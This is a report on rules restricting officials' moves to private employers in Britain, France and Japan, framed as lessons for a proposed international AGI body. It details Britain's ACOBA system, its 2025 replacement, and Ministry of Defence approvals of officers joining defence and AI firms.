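# Rules on officials moving to private employers in Britain, France and Japan, and what they suggest for an international AGI body

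## What are rules on officials' later jobs meant to prevent?

Many governments restrict the jobs that ministers, civil servants and military officers may take after they leave public service. The restrictions apply to the "revolving door", the movement of people between public office and the companies that the office regulates, buys from or funds. The usual restriction is a cooling-off period, a set time after leaving office when a person may not take certain jobs or do certain things in a new job. According to the OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026*, 75% of the organisation's member countries, most of them wealthy democracies, had cooling-off rules in 2025, up from 70% in 2022.

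Britain has relied mainly on published advice about officials' moves to private employers, France lets an independent authority refuse a move, and Japan forbids ministries to find jobs for their own staff. Any new public institution that works closely with private companies has to choose among such designs. One such institution, so far only proposed, is an international body that several states would set up to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) or to inspect and license the companies developing it.

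### Four harms

The British government gives its reasons in two documents, the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules* and the UK government's longer *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. Together they cover four harms.

- A job can be a reward for past favours. The chief executive of a South African gambling board left to become a director of a gaming company he had overseen, a case that the anti-corruption group Transparency International's *Regulating the Revolving Door* (2010) describes.
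- An employer can gain inside information, as when a government buyer who has read every bidder's prices goes to work for one of the bidders.
- A former official can exploit contacts. David Cameron, a former British prime minister, lobbied the finance minister directly for public loans to Greensill Capital, the failing company that employed him.
- An official can favour a future employer while still in post. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force buyer, agreed to a higher price for Boeing's tanker aircraft than she thought right, while seeking a job at Boeing.

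Favours and rewards may be part of one bargain, but either can occur alone. A company may hire a helpful official who never expected a job, and an official may treat an industry leniently in the hope of an offer that never comes. Transparency International UK's *Managing Revolving Door Risks in Westminster* (2023) uses "going soft" for officials who adopt lax rules to signal sympathy with a sector.

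Bribery law deals poorly with jobs given as rewards, because a prosecutor has to tie the benefit to a decision the official made. South Korea found this link so hard to prove that it banned gifts to officials above a set value, whatever the giver's purpose, according to *Preventing and Managing Conflicts of Interest in the Public Sector* (2021), a guide for the G20 countries by the World Bank, the OECD and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Rules on later jobs rest on similar reasoning, since it is far easier to establish where a former official works than why the company made the offer.

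The harm from an official's inside information and contacts mostly comes after the official has left. Researchers can estimate what contacts are worth. Transparency International cites a US finding that lobbyists who had once worked in a senator's office lost 21% of their revenue, on average, as soon as that senator left office. The lobbyists' knowledge of the subject had presumably not changed, so lost access must explain much of the drop.

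### The tools and their reach

The strictest cooling-off periods bar officials from taking the job at all. In China, officials who held leading positions may not join businesses directly related to their former duties for three years, and other civil servants may not for two. The delay makes inside information and contacts less useful, since prices and plans go out of date and old colleagues move on. It also makes a job less useful as a reward. But a fixed term works poorly for secrets, which may outlast it. Transparency International prefers limits on inside information that last until the matter closes or becomes public, and *Preventing and Managing Conflicts of Interest in the Public Sector* recommends lifetime limits on classified information, unless it becomes public sooner.

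Under prior approval, a departing official must have a new job cleared before taking it up, and a reviewer compares the job with the official's past work. Below the top grades, British civil servants need to apply only if they meet one of seven triggers, such as official dealings with the employer in their last two years or access to its competitors' commercially sensitive information. Prior approval is the tool best suited to spotting a job offered as a reward, because the reviewer can ask what the applicant decided about the company and when. However, the reviewer depends on the applicant and the old department to supply complete and accurate records.

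Conditional approval, called "compatibility with reservations" in France, lets an official take the job subject to limits. The official may have to stay out of the employer's dealings with their old department, or out of one part of the employer's business. These limits protect information and restrict the use of contacts, while burdening the individual less than a refusal would. They do little to stop the job from serving as a reward, since the official still receives the salary.

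A lobbying ban bars a former official from contacting government on a new employer's behalf for a set time. Britain's general rule is two years for ministers and the most senior officials, and Canada's is five. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Lobbying* (2023) justifies the British ban by the "unique address book" that people acquire in government. Such a ban covers only the use of contacts, and does so incompletely, because a former official can still tell a colleague whom to ring and what to say. Transparency International UK wants the British rules to prohibit such advice too. It found advisory titles in 151 of the 604 roles on which former ministers and senior officials sought official advice between January 2017 and June 2022, though a title alone does not show what the advice was about. The ban also does not cover contacts abroad. When Philip Hammond, a former finance minister,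 became an adviser to the bank OakNorth, its co-founder praised his "connectivity with finance ministers and business leaders in other countries".

Some governments also ban ministries from arranging jobs for their departing officials. These bans target a practice best known from Japan, *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"), in which officials retire into companies or bodies linked to their ministry, often with its help. A company that hires retirees placed by a ministry can earn the goodwill of the whole ministry, even if no single official has done it a favour. A reviewer who looks only at individual officials' records could therefore miss the exchange. The bans do not cover jobs that officials find for themselves.

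Publishing decisions on officials' later jobs helps prevent all four harms, but only weakly. Norway puts its decisions online, and journalists there routinely go through them. Exposure deters officials who value their reputation if outsiders know enough about their former work to see a problem.

Penalties make the other tools effective. Governments can fine or prosecute the former official or cut their pension. They can also penalise the employer, which often has more to lose. According to the US Department of Justice, Boeing agreed to pay $565 million to settle its civil liability over Druyun and two other matters. South Africa's Public Service Commission has proposed acting earlier, by including clauses in government contracts that forbid a company to recruit the officials it works with.

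### Why a later ban cannot undo an earlier favour

The Druyun case shows the limits of rules that begin on the day an official leaves. Government Executive's *Ex-Boeing CFO pleads guilty in Air Force procurement scandal* (2004) reported that Druyun had enormous influence over an Air Force procurement budget of nearly $30 billion a year. Between 23 September and 5 November 2002, Boeing's finance chief, Michael Sears, held secret job talks with her. She was then overseeing the negotiation of a $20 billion lease of 100 tankers, according to a prosecutors' statement released by the US Department of Defense (2004). She accepted a higher price for the lease partly as a "parting gift to Boeing", according to court records quoted in Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*. She also passed Boeing information about a European rival's offer, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported,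 and agreed to pay $100 million more for an upgrade to NATO's radar aircraft than she believed the work was worth.

If a strict two-year lobbying ban had then applied to her and she had obeyed it, she would have made no calls to the Air Force. But the prices were already agreed and Boeing already had its rival's information, so even a ten-year ban would have recovered no more of the money.

A bar on taking the job is different because it can influence an official's motives while she is still in office. If she knows that a contractor cannot hire her for some years, she has less reason to please it. A contributor to the London School of Economics' LSE blog argues for barring people who leave high-risk procurement roles from joining potential suppliers. Such a bar still leaves gaps, such as jobs for an official's relatives. Boeing had employed Druyun's daughter and the daughter's fiancé, and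 Druyun said that she felt indebted to the company. Tufts University's *The Boeing Tanker Case* notes that US conflict-of-interest law did not specifically prohibit those arrangements.

Rules meant to stop officials doing favours for future employers therefore need to apply before the officials leave office. US procurement officials must disclose a job approach from a company bidding for a contract they are working on, and then either reject it or withdraw from the procurement. Druyun pleaded guilty to a conspiracy offence over her job negotiations and was sentenced to nine months in prison. She could be punished because the law covered the period when she was still a public servant.

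### Who decides, and what the decision covers

Some bodies that review officials' later jobs can only give advice. In the most senior British civil service cases, a regulator called the Civil Service Commission gives its opinion and the prime minister normally makes the final decision. Transparency International UK points out that the British rules are in codes of conduct, which courts cannot enforce. In France, the refusals and conditions issued by the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life are legally binding. Advice alone can still influence employers and former officials who fear bad publicity, but it has little effect on others. Critics have called the British rules "toothless", as Allott (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*.

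Even when rules are legally binding, someone has to check whether people comply. The OECD found that only 14% of its members track ministers' moves into sectors they formerly regulated, and 17% track such moves by top officials.

Governments must also choose between restricting which jobs former officials take and restricting what they do in those jobs. In South Korea, officials covered by the law may not, for three years after leaving, join institutions closely connected with the work their department did during their last five years in office. The United States mostly restricts conduct. A former executive-branch official may join almost any company, but may never represent it to the government on a particular contract or lawsuit that he or she worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for similar matters that were only under the official's responsibility during the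 last year of service. For one year, senior officials also may not try to influence their old agency on someone else's behalf. Breaking these rules is a crime.

Conduct rules leave people free to earn a living, but breaches can be hard to detect because one may consist of a single private phone call. A breach of a job ban is easier to detect because it usually shows up on the company's website or payroll. The US system therefore adds a job ban where the most money is involved, barring some procurement officials from accepting pay from a contractor for a year.

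### Why defence and security are harder cases

Transparency International UK found that 39 of 48 defence roles, or 81%, overlapped with the person's former government brief. The share was 29% across all 604 roles in its data, and about a quarter excluding defence. Forty-eight roles is a small number, and an overlap does not prove misconduct, but the gap is wide and roughly what one would expect from the structure of the industry.

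A national government is often the only domestic customer for warships or missiles, and it buys them from a handful of companies. An official who has bought arms for the government and then joins the industry will probably work for a company he or she has dealt with, or for its direct rival. Conditions that seem modest, such as a ban on dealing with the former department, can then rule out most of the work in the new job.

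Secrecy weakens the checks that work elsewhere. Journalists cannot compare a new post with a classified programme they don't know about, and an outside reviewer may lack clearance to see the file. Ministries therefore have a reason to vet their own people, which leaves the decision to the applicant's colleagues, who are also the new employer's customers. In Britain the Cabinet Office sends military applicants to their own department for guidance. Secret information also keeps its value after a two-year restriction ends, because a weapon may stay in service for decades longer.

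Armed forces need young people in most ranks and retire many officers well before the normal pension age. An officer who leaves at 50 with children at school usually needs another salary, while a diplomat who leaves at 65 may not. Many of these officers, and the engineers and intelligence analysts who work beside them, have skills that few employers outside defence want. Barring a submarine sonar specialist from the defence industry for several years comes close to keeping that person out of work, and deprives the state's suppliers of someone they need.

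### The case for letting people move

The British rules that list these harms also describe movement out of government as in the public interest. Transparency International UK, a critic of the current system, agrees that movement can bring useful knowledge into government, citing Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which brought together officials and private supply-chain specialists. The UK government accepted in *Strengthening Ethics and Integrity in Central Government* (2023) that the system needed reform at a time when "far fewer people stay in government service for life". A person who plans to spend five years in a ministry will look at the exit terms before joining. Gisela Stuart, head of the Civil Service Commission, said in its *Advising on exits* (2026) that a review of the rules would consider how to make movement in and out "possible and positive".

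People disagree about how much restriction recruits will tolerate. In July 2026, Britain's Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, recommended that the government explore penalties for breaches, including for employers. It also warned, as Allott reported, that harsher enforcement might deter talented people from public service and weaken the civil service in the long run. The LSE contributor is less worried about this and argues that the public may expect more of public servants than businesses expect of their employees. How many good candidates strict rules deter is an empirical question, and the number probably varies by profession.

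Paying officials while they wait to take a new job can narrow the disagreement. By 2010 Brazil was paying former senior officials the equivalent of their old salary during a four-month cooling-off period. British departments are expected to try first to redeploy an official who has to wait, and may consider compensation if they have no suitable work to offer.

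## How did Britain vet former officials' jobs, and why did it close its committee?

Britain's Business Appointment Rules date from 1975. They apply to former ministers and to Crown servants, who include civil servants, diplomats, intelligence officers and members of the armed forces. Until 12 October 2025 the most senior cases went to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), an independent public body sponsored by the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government. ACOBA advised on jobs for former ministers, permanent secretaries (the officials who run departments), directors general (one grade below) and the most senior special advisers (ministers' political aides). Departments dealt with everyone else, and the Civil Service Commission says they handle the vast majority of applications.

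### One application, step by step

A director general who left the transport ministry in January and wanted to join a railway company in September, for example, would have needed advice before signing a contract or announcing the move. The same rule applied to every new post, paid or unpaid, for two years after she left. The UK government's current guidance sets out the stages of this process, with the Civil Service Commission now in ACOBA's role.

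A former official applied through her old department, using a form that described the new job and any dealings she had had with the company while in office. Someone in her former management chain countersigned the form, and the department added its own information and sent it to ACOBA. The committee could ask that department or others further questions. It then gave her a provisional recommendation, and she could object or supply more facts before the final advice went to the prime minister, who made the decision. For a special adviser, the permanent secretary of the old department decided instead. Former ministers received ACOBA's advice directly, with no one above them to make the decision, and the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rulebook for ministers, required them to follow it.

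The general two-year lobbying ban applied to her. Whether contact counts as lobbying depends largely on who starts it. Under the current guidance, former officials may accept a ministry's invitation to a meeting, or send the ministry factual updates through channels the company already uses. They may not ask for a meeting, make introductions or promote the company's position, unless government has opened a consultation or similar process. Another condition, now standard at this level, bars work on bids for government contracts.

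ACOBA could also recommend a waiting period. Permanent secretaries had to wait at least three months unless the committee saw no cause for concern, and the maximum for anyone was two years. Waiting periods and lobbying bans run from the last day of paid service, so the imagined director general, who started her new job eight months after she left, would have had 16 months of her two-year lobbying ban left. The duty not to use privileged information has no end date.

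Applicants face more restrictions the more their new job overlaps with their old one. Under the current guidance, applicants are expected not to work in a sector for which they held regulatory or commercial responsibility, though they and their departments can argue for exceptions. People returning to an earlier profession are treated more leniently because they had experience of the sector before they entered government. That reasoning makes sense for skills and contacts but is less persuasive for information, since an engineer who returns to industry after three years in a ministry may know as much about competitors' bids as a career official does.

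The committee could not block an appointment. It could at most state that it considered the appointment unsuitable, which the UK government's rules reserve for exceptional cases. The guidance gives the example of an official who has seen commercially sensitive information, because a delay or a condition cannot always remove the risk. Even if the committee called an appointment unsuitable, the prime minister could allow it.

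The procedure was designed for one job with one employer, so it suited consultants poorly. Under the current guidance, a former official who sets up her own consultancy must apply again for each client. She does not have to do this if she joins a large advisory firm whose clients change constantly. Instead, she normally gets a general restriction on the scope of her work, and she and the firm must judge which clients it covers.

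ACOBA published its advice once the applicant had taken up the job or announced it, so the public record leaves out jobs that people dropped after hearing an unfavourable provisional view. A count of published letters will therefore understate the committee's influence, perhaps by a lot, because people were most likely to drop the worst proposals. Departments published shorter summaries for directors and deputy directors, the two grades below director general, and the new employer had to be told about any conditions.

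A breach led to little more than bad publicity. ACOBA did not normally accept applications from people who had already started the job, so someone who ignored the rules could end up with no conditions, while a colleague who applied on time got a two-year lobbying ban.

### The case against ACOBA

The committee dealt with more than 370 cases in 2024–25, by far its largest caseload, after more than 100 ministers left office following the 2024 general election. It worked on another 235 in the next six months. Isabel Doverty, its interim chair, gave these figures in a parting letter to MPs and said the committee had coped only because the Cabinet Office provided more staff (Markson, *The end of Acoba*, 2025).

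Eric Pickles, who chaired ACOBA from 2020 to 2025, told MPs in June 2025 that the regulator was "dead in the water, next to useless, utterly pointless", according to Markson's *Revolving-doors shakeup* (2025).

The most common complaint was that ACOBA's advice had no legal force. In 2023 Sue Gray, a former head of propriety and ethics at the Cabinet Office, was leaving the civil service to work for the Labour Party, then in opposition. Gray and the party both promised to accept the committee's judgement. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, welcomed the promise but argued that letting people ignore the committee without penalty undermined the system.

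For years, reviewers recommended a legal basis for the rules, but none of their proposals had become law when ACOBA closed. In 2017 the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee proposed a statutory scheme with a prohibited period after people left office. ACOBA was cautious about the idea in its *2016-17 Annual Report* (2017) and asked for a study of the costs and benefits, to find the point at which such a scheme would start to hurt recruitment. After the Greensill affair, Boardman's *Development and Use of Supply Chain Finance* recommended putting the restrictions on a legal footing for both ministers and civil servants. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, called for wider rules and legal enforcement in *Upholding Standards in Public Life*. MPs repeated the demand in a December 2022 report, summarised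 in Wired-GOV's *Rule-breaking former ministers should face legal action, say MPs in new report*.

Making the rules legally binding would not have helped much unless someone also checked that people followed them, and almost nobody did. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government's management of the Business Appointment Rules* (2017) found that no department had assurance that its former staff kept to the rules after they left. Most departments thought compliance was the leavers' responsibility. If the imagined director general had phoned an old colleague about a rail contract, the most likely way for anyone to find out was for the colleague to report it.

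Critics also doubted that departments treated similar cases consistently when officials below the top grades were involved. In *Standards Matter 2*, the Committee on Standards in Public Life asked the Cabinet Office to ensure consistency and departments to publish details of how they applied the rules. By June 2026, according to Transparency International UK's *EIC Evidence Annexes* (2026), many departments were giving figures in their annual accounts, including the Cabinet Office and the environment and culture ministries, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was not. Consistency below the top grades matters because a deputy director who manages a contract may know more about a supplier's prices than the permanent secretary does.

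ACOBA depended on departments for the facts of each case, and Doverty's letter also complained that busy departments tended to treat its requests as "important but not urgent". Her other criticism, which fits the Druyun case, was that government looked at the risks too late. She thought officials should learn about the rules when they join and manage possible conflicts throughout their service, but in practice the subject came up only when someone was about to leave.

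### What the old system had in its favour

The official defence of the system rests on publicity. The UK government's *Business appointment rules return* (2026), the form on which departments report their decisions, states that openness about the advice helps to keep compliance high. This is plausible, because a former permanent secretary who hopes for several directorships has a reputation to protect, and an employer that knows the conditions cannot tell a journalist it was unaware of them. Gray and the Labour Party accepted ACOBA's judgement in advance although nothing compelled them to. But the National Audit Office's findings mean that departments had no good way of knowing whether compliance was high, and publishing the advice does not reveal what former officials discuss in private.

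Most moves carry little risk. About seven in ten of the roles in Transparency International UK's data did not overlap with the person's former government brief. Many applications concern work that few people would object to, such as teaching, a newspaper column or an unpaid seat on a charity's board. Of the 54 applications that former ministers submitted between 13 October 2025 and the end of March 2026, 18 fell into this lower-risk category, according to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026). A quick check and a standard letter may be enough for cases like these, and a system with criminal penalties would be excessive.

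The defence is weakest for the minority of jobs where a company stands to gain a lot. In these cases the former official has a strong financial reason to accept bad publicity, and the employer may be hiring them only for their contacts or information.

### The system since October 2025

Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, set out the plan for replacing ACOBA in July 2025. Ministers promised "tougher rules, fewer bodies and clearer lines of accountability", but McFadden's letter to the Civil Service Commission was mostly about efficiency. He wrote that applicants waited weeks or months for a decision, and that this put people off government jobs. He also expected faster decisions to reduce breaches, because applicants would have less reason to give up on the process. The prime minister had also decided that it made more sense to use bodies that already oversaw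 the civil service and the Ministerial Code than to keep a separate committee.

These reasons only partly match the case against ACOBA. Most of its critics had complained that its advice was weak, and a faster adviser with the same powers would not fix that. ACOBA (2025) told applicants where to send their papers from 13 October, and the work is now divided as follows.

| Applicant | Adviser until 12 October 2025 | Adviser since 13 October 2025 | Who decides now |
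|---|---|---|---|
| Former ministers | ACOBA | Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards | No separate decision; the Ministerial Code requires them to follow the advice |
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | ACOBA | Civil Service Commission | Prime minister, or the first minister in Scotland or Wales |
| Most senior special advisers | ACOBA | Civil Service Commission | Permanent secretary of the former department |
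| Civil servants in lower grades | Own department | Own department, with audits by the Commission | Own department |

The Civil Service Commission, which already regulated recruitment into the civil service, now also oversees the jobs people take after leaving. Its head, Gisela Stuart, and a panel of three other commissioners decide what advice it gives. Before accepting the work, she asked for enough staff and money, a better website, and the revised rules in good time. Alex Burghart, an opposition spokesman, questioned whether the Commission should deal with special advisers at all. He argued that its job is to protect an impartial civil service in which people get jobs on merit, whereas special advisers are political appointees who face no open competition. The Independent Adviser, Laurie Magnus, was a more obvious choice for ministers' cases, since he already advised serving ministers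 on their private interests.

Both bodies now sort applications into two levels. Level 1 covers unpaid work, academic posts, journalism and other low-risk jobs, and has a shorter form. Level 2 covers everything else, and departments must verify what the applicant says. McFadden also asked the Commission to consider late applications from people who admit the mistake and agree to follow the process, so that they at least receive conditions. Stuart's staff have since developed a method for doing this.

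The main new penalty applies only to ministers. McFadden said that former ministers who seriously breach the rules would have to repay any severance they had received. Under separate changes in the UK government's *Ethics and Integrity Commission to drive up standards across the public sector*, ministers who leave after a serious breach of the Ministerial Code, or after less than six months in office, get no severance. Some former ministers who break the appointment rules will therefore have nothing to repay. For the others, the penalty is a single fixed sum that a company keen to hire them could easily reimburse.

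Doverty welcomed this penalty but wanted consequences for all applicants, including civil servants. She worried more that people would lose confidence in the system if two bodies and every department applied similar rules at different speeds or with different strictness. She did not expect the reorganisation to achieve much unless the government also simplified and strengthened the rules.

### The first results

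In February 2026 Stuart told the Cabinet Office minister that the Commission had published 21 cases (Stuart 2026, *Second quarterly update on BARs*). The Commission was taking about 8 working days to reach provisional advice in Level 1 cases and 11 in Level 2 cases, but applications also spent 19 days with other bodies in Level 1 cases and 41 in Level 2 cases. Most of the wait was outside the Commission's control, much as Doverty had described under ACOBA, and Stuart asked the minister to help reduce it.

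Former ministers seem to get answers sooner. In the period to 31 March 2026, Magnus, the Independent Adviser, considered 61 applications, including seven that arrived while ACOBA was winding down. For those received after the handover, provisional advice took an average of 3.5 working days at Level 1 and 14.9 at Level 2. He met his Level 2 target of 20 working days, which includes time spent consulting departments, in 97% of cases. Magnus attributes the speed to links his staff had already built with permanent secretaries' offices while checking serving ministers' interests.

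The two sets of figures may not cover the same stages. Stuart's 41 days cover the wider application process, which for a civil servant begins in the old department and ends with a decision by the prime minister. Still, a gap this large between ministers and officials is the kind of divergence Doverty warned about, and it appeared within months.

All these numbers measure speed, not whether former officials obey their conditions. The procedure for handling breaches has changed little. When a former minister breaks the rules, the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards writes to them, generally publishes the letter and may inform the prime minister.

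The audits of departments are a more substantial change, because they reach the grades where most applications arise. By February the Commission had held initial discussions with 14 departments and the Scottish Government. Full audits began in April and will check 2025–26 applications across 20 ministerial departments for inconsistencies between departments and regions, as Markson reported in *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* (2026). Because the audits' stated subject is how departments handle applications, auditors could find every decision sound and still not know whether applicants kept to their conditions afterwards, the gap the National Audit Office identified in 2017.

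### Penalties, employers and the next set of rules

In March 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked the new Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, financial disclosure and the Business Appointment Rules. The request followed the scandal over Peter Mandelson, whom Starmer had sacked as ambassador to Washington. The Commission reported on 9 July. Its chair, Doug Chalmers, told MPs in a letter that lobbying was its priority because it saw a need for immediate action there, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Ethics and Integrity Commission on the EIC's Report* (2026). The Commission judged that the appointment rules needed modernising.

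The report asked the Cabinet Office to explore penalties for individuals and employers, and recommended a central public register of serious breaches. Allott reported that the register would name both the former official and the company that hired them. ACOBA's letters had put the pressure almost entirely on the individual. A company that expects to be named for a breach has its own reason to check whether a recruit has clearance, particularly if it sells to government.

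It is harder to decide whether rule-breakers should face legal penalties as well as publicity. Witnesses told the Ethics and Integrity Commission that only legal enforcement would deal with non-compliance, and that legal experts thought the rules unenforceable without criminal penalties. The Commission did not recommend criminal penalties because they might harm recruitment. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026), a campaign group's response published the same day, dismissed that worry and argued that government should not employ people whom fair and clear rules would put off. The group doubted that naming rule-breakers would deter many of them and wanted stronger penalties with legal force.

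Contracts offer a possible middle course. The Institute for Government has proposed restrictive covenants, which are clauses in civil servants' employment contracts that set out what they may do after leaving. Many private companies use such clauses to stop senior staff from joining a competitor straight away. Officials would know the terms before accepting the job, which answers part of Doverty's complaint about timing. The government could also sue over a breach without creating a new crime, but it would have to find out about the breach first. Ministers would need a different arrangement because they have no employment contract.

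The Civil Service Commission has been conducting its own review of the rules for civil servants, with a public consultation that closed on 1 July 2026. Its *BARs Policy Review* asks what the main purpose of the rules should be, whether they focus on the right risks, and whether penalties or contractual obligations could make people comply, but it gives no conclusions. The Commission planned to finish by autumn, after the first round of audits. Its recommendations will go to ministers, who are responsible for the rules and can decline to change them. In November 2026 the Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* presented reform as part of a wider effort to open up the civil service.

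## What happens when British defence and security officials join companies?

Most of the senior people who leave British defence for a company start work within a month, under conditions set by the Ministry of Defence. Since October 2025 the ministry has also handled the cases of the highest-ranking generals and admirals, which used to go to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA).

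### Who vets whom

The armed forces grade senior officers by stars. A brigadier or commodore has one star, a major general or rear admiral two, a lieutenant general or vice admiral three, and a full general or admiral four. Under the old system, the Ministry of Defence decided cases for one- and two-star officers itself, while three- and four-star officers needed advice from ACOBA. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) covered Air Marshal Ian Gale, a three-star officer joining the aviation contractor Draken Europe. A month later, ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) covered General Sir Patrick Sanders, a former head of the Army who wanted to advise the drone maker Stark.

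Under the UK government's current guidance, former senior members of the armed forces and intelligence agencies should consult their own department, not the Civil Service Commission. In March 2026 the Ministry of Defence published four decisions on three-star officers, none of which mentions outside advice on the individual case.

Outside scrutiny of generals and admirals has therefore shrunk. A four-star general who wanted to join Stark today would apply to a ministry that might buy Stark's drones. The Commission's new audits seem unlikely to make up for this because, as Markson reported, they cover only officials below director general, the civilian equivalent of a three-star officer.

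The gap has a precedent. ACOBA's *Ninth Report 2006–2008* (2008) records that the committee advised on very senior officers for only part of those two years. By 2016 it was advising on them again. In a case from that year, an armed forces charity announced Sir Andrew Gregory, the ministry's former personnel chief, as its chief executive before he had sought ACOBA's advice. Civil Service World's *Watchdog rebukes former Ministry of Defence HR chief* (2016) reported that ACOBA refused to approve the job retrospectively and published its exchange with the ministry's top official. ACOBA could not stop Gregory taking the job, but the public learned that he had applied too late.

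The change is harder to measure for intelligence staff because the agencies have their own version of the rules, and the ministry's tables for 2025 do not name an intelligence agency as anyone's last employer. Some contacts also last longer than any restriction. Sir John Sawers left as head of the foreign intelligence service MI6 in 2014. *The Palantir pipeline* (Young, Tucker and Cadwalladr, 2026) reports that in 2019 he arranged for the chief executive of Palantir, an American data company, to meet one of Britain's most senior civil servants.

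Senior civilians who leave the same ministry still get an independent review of their new roles, even for charity work. David Williams, its former permanent secretary, wanted an unpaid seat on the board of the charity organising the 2027 Invictus Games, a sports event for wounded veterans. The Civil Service Commission's *Trustee, Invictus UK 2027 Ltd* (2026) assesses whether the seat could be a reward, what he knew and whom he could influence.

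### A year of decisions

The Ministry of Defence publishes its decisions on one- and two-star officers, and on civilians of matching grades, every quarter. *MOD business appointment rules* (2025) lists 14 jobs for January to March, and the tables for the next three quarters add 4, 10 and 9. In total, 32 people took 37 jobs in 2025. All 37 went ahead with conditions, and the ministry did not make anyone wait before starting.

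| Kind of employer | Jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancies, advisory firms and self-employment | 18 | PwC, Boston Consulting Group, Turner and Townsend |
| Arms makers, shipbuilders and specialist military suppliers | 13 | BAE Systems, Babcock, Lockheed Martin, Elbit, Anduril |
| Data and AI software companies | 2 | Palantir, Arondite |
| Others | 4 | Mitie (facilities), Unipart (logistics) |

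The grouping is approximate and understates work for arms makers. Rear Admiral James Parkin, for example, counts as self-employed, but his consultancy's clients included Stark and the uncrewed-boat maker Kraken.

Like ACOBA's published letters, these tables cover only jobs that people took up or announced, so a refusal would not normally appear. The ministry also has to learn that someone has taken up or announced a job before it can list it. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD business appointment rules index* notes that for April to June 2024 nobody had notified the ministry of any job taken up. The ministry's annual reports give a fuller count. Prospect's *The defence industry's revolving door* (2026) found that they record 106 requests over three financial years. The ministry approved all of them, some with conditions.

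In 36 of the 37 cases the ministry imposed the same three conditions. The person may not use inside information that would give the employer an unfair advantage. For 12 months after leaving, they also may not use official contacts to influence policy or win government business, and may not advise on bids or contracts relating to the ministry's work. The usual lobbying ban for the most senior civil servants lasts twice as long. The condition on contacts exempts "routine contact on matters aligned with Government policy", which could cover much of what a defence company wants to discuss.

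Only six entries contain a restriction tailored to the official's past work. Michael Wareing, a director of personnel reform, had helped prepare the business case for a programme on which Arondite might bid. The ministry barred him from any related bidding for a year. Richard Weltch, a deputy director who joined PwC, may not work on the firm's new or existing Navy contracts, also for a year.

Other moves look just as close but carry only the standard conditions. Rear Admiral Rex Cox ran the National Shipbuilding Office until 31 December 2024 and joined Babcock, which builds warships, the next day. Brigadier Lee Daley commanded a defence training college and, three days after leaving, started running "Defence Individual Training" at Babcock. If that job involves the ministry's own training contracts, as its title suggests, it is hard to see how he could do it without advising on their subject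 matter. Each decision may have a good explanation, but the tables give no reasons and don't show whether the applicant had dealt with the employer while in office.

Prospect had to find such dealings in other records. It found that a civil servant responsible for military communications projects met PA Consulting's contract lead for the programme in March 2024 and joined the firm that July. The civil servant had declared the move, and the ministry had approved it.

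### Starting work before service ends

Of the 37 jobs, 15 began within a week of the person's last day of service and another six began before it. The early starts are possible because an officer can leave their post months before their last day of service, presumably to use up leave they are owed.

Air Commodore Matthew Bressani, Head Military Strategic Effects, left his post on 16 October 2025 and became Lockheed Martin UK's head of strategic engagement for air on 8 December. His service did not end until 15 February 2026, so for about ten weeks he had a job with a major arms company while still in Crown service. The civil service rules count waiting periods and bans from the last day of paid service, not from the day an official leaves the post. The ministry counted Bressani's 12-month restrictions from the same point, so they last until February 2027, about 14 months after he started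 the job.

The risk it identified was more immediate. Bressani's post had given him some connection with the Defence Investment Plan, the government's forthcoming plan for military spending, or at least the ministry thought the subject too sensitive to ignore. It "requested" that he not contribute to Lockheed Martin's strategy until 1 January 2026 or the plan's publication, whichever came later. Tying the restriction to how long the information stays secret makes more sense than setting an arbitrary number of months. But it is only a request, and his colleagues at the company would be most likely to know if he ignored it.

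The ministry does not always count restrictions from an official's last day of service. Major General Richard Clements, who managed military bases and infrastructure, joined Mitie 40 days before his service ended. Besides the standard conditions, he is barred from supporting new defence bids for six months "from leaving the post". The table does not include the date he left that post, so outsiders cannot work out when the restriction ends.

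### How the ministry and the Commission handle similar cases

The ministry's letters on three-star officers contain more reasoning than the tables. Lieutenant General Sir Charles Stickland, a former Chief of Joint Operations, received approval for at least three jobs, and the ministry published all three decisions on 24 March 2026.

AeroMed, an American supplier of aircraft components, wanted Stickland to advise its main board on the defence and security environment in Britain and Europe. The company had no direct contracts with the Ministry of Defence, and Stickland confirmed that he had not dealt with it in office. The ministry's *Business Appointment Application* (2026) therefore finds a low risk that the job was a reward. It also identifies risks from his contacts and his possible knowledge of defence secrets. For two years he may not use either for the company, advise on bids for the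 ministry's work, or advise AeroMed on buying companies in the ministry's supply chain.

DXC Technology was a harder case, since it holds several multimillion-pound contracts with the Ministry of Defence, including one for a mission-planning system. The ministry again rated the reward risk as low, because Stickland confirmed that he had no official involvement with the company. For two years, he may not advise DXC on opportunities in the British defence market or deal directly with government on its behalf. For his work at Databricks, a data and AI company that has no direct contracts with the ministry, the ministry also barred him from any sales or business development for 12 months. It did not apply that wider ban to his work for DXC, although DXC already supplies the ministry.

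The Ministry of Defence says in all three letters that it took account of ACOBA's earlier advice on senior officers joining "investment firms". It says the same in its letter on Vice Admiral Guy Robinson, who joined Oaklin Consulting. None of the four companies is an investment firm, which suggests that officials reused standard text. The letters also omit the date each officer left, so readers cannot work out how long he waited or when his restrictions expire.

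Paul Lincoln, the Ministry of Defence's second most senior civil servant until 9 May 2025, went through the independent route. The Civil Service Commission's *Paid appointment with Quantexa Limited* (2026) covers his plan to advise Quantexa, a data analytics company that has contracts with several government departments but not with the ministry. The ministry told the Commission that Lincoln had been responsible for digital transformation and cyber security, which overlapped with Quantexa's products, though other officials ran the relevant procurement. It also said that he had influence at the highest level of the ministry and its major suppliers, and that Quantexa might try to sell to the ministry.

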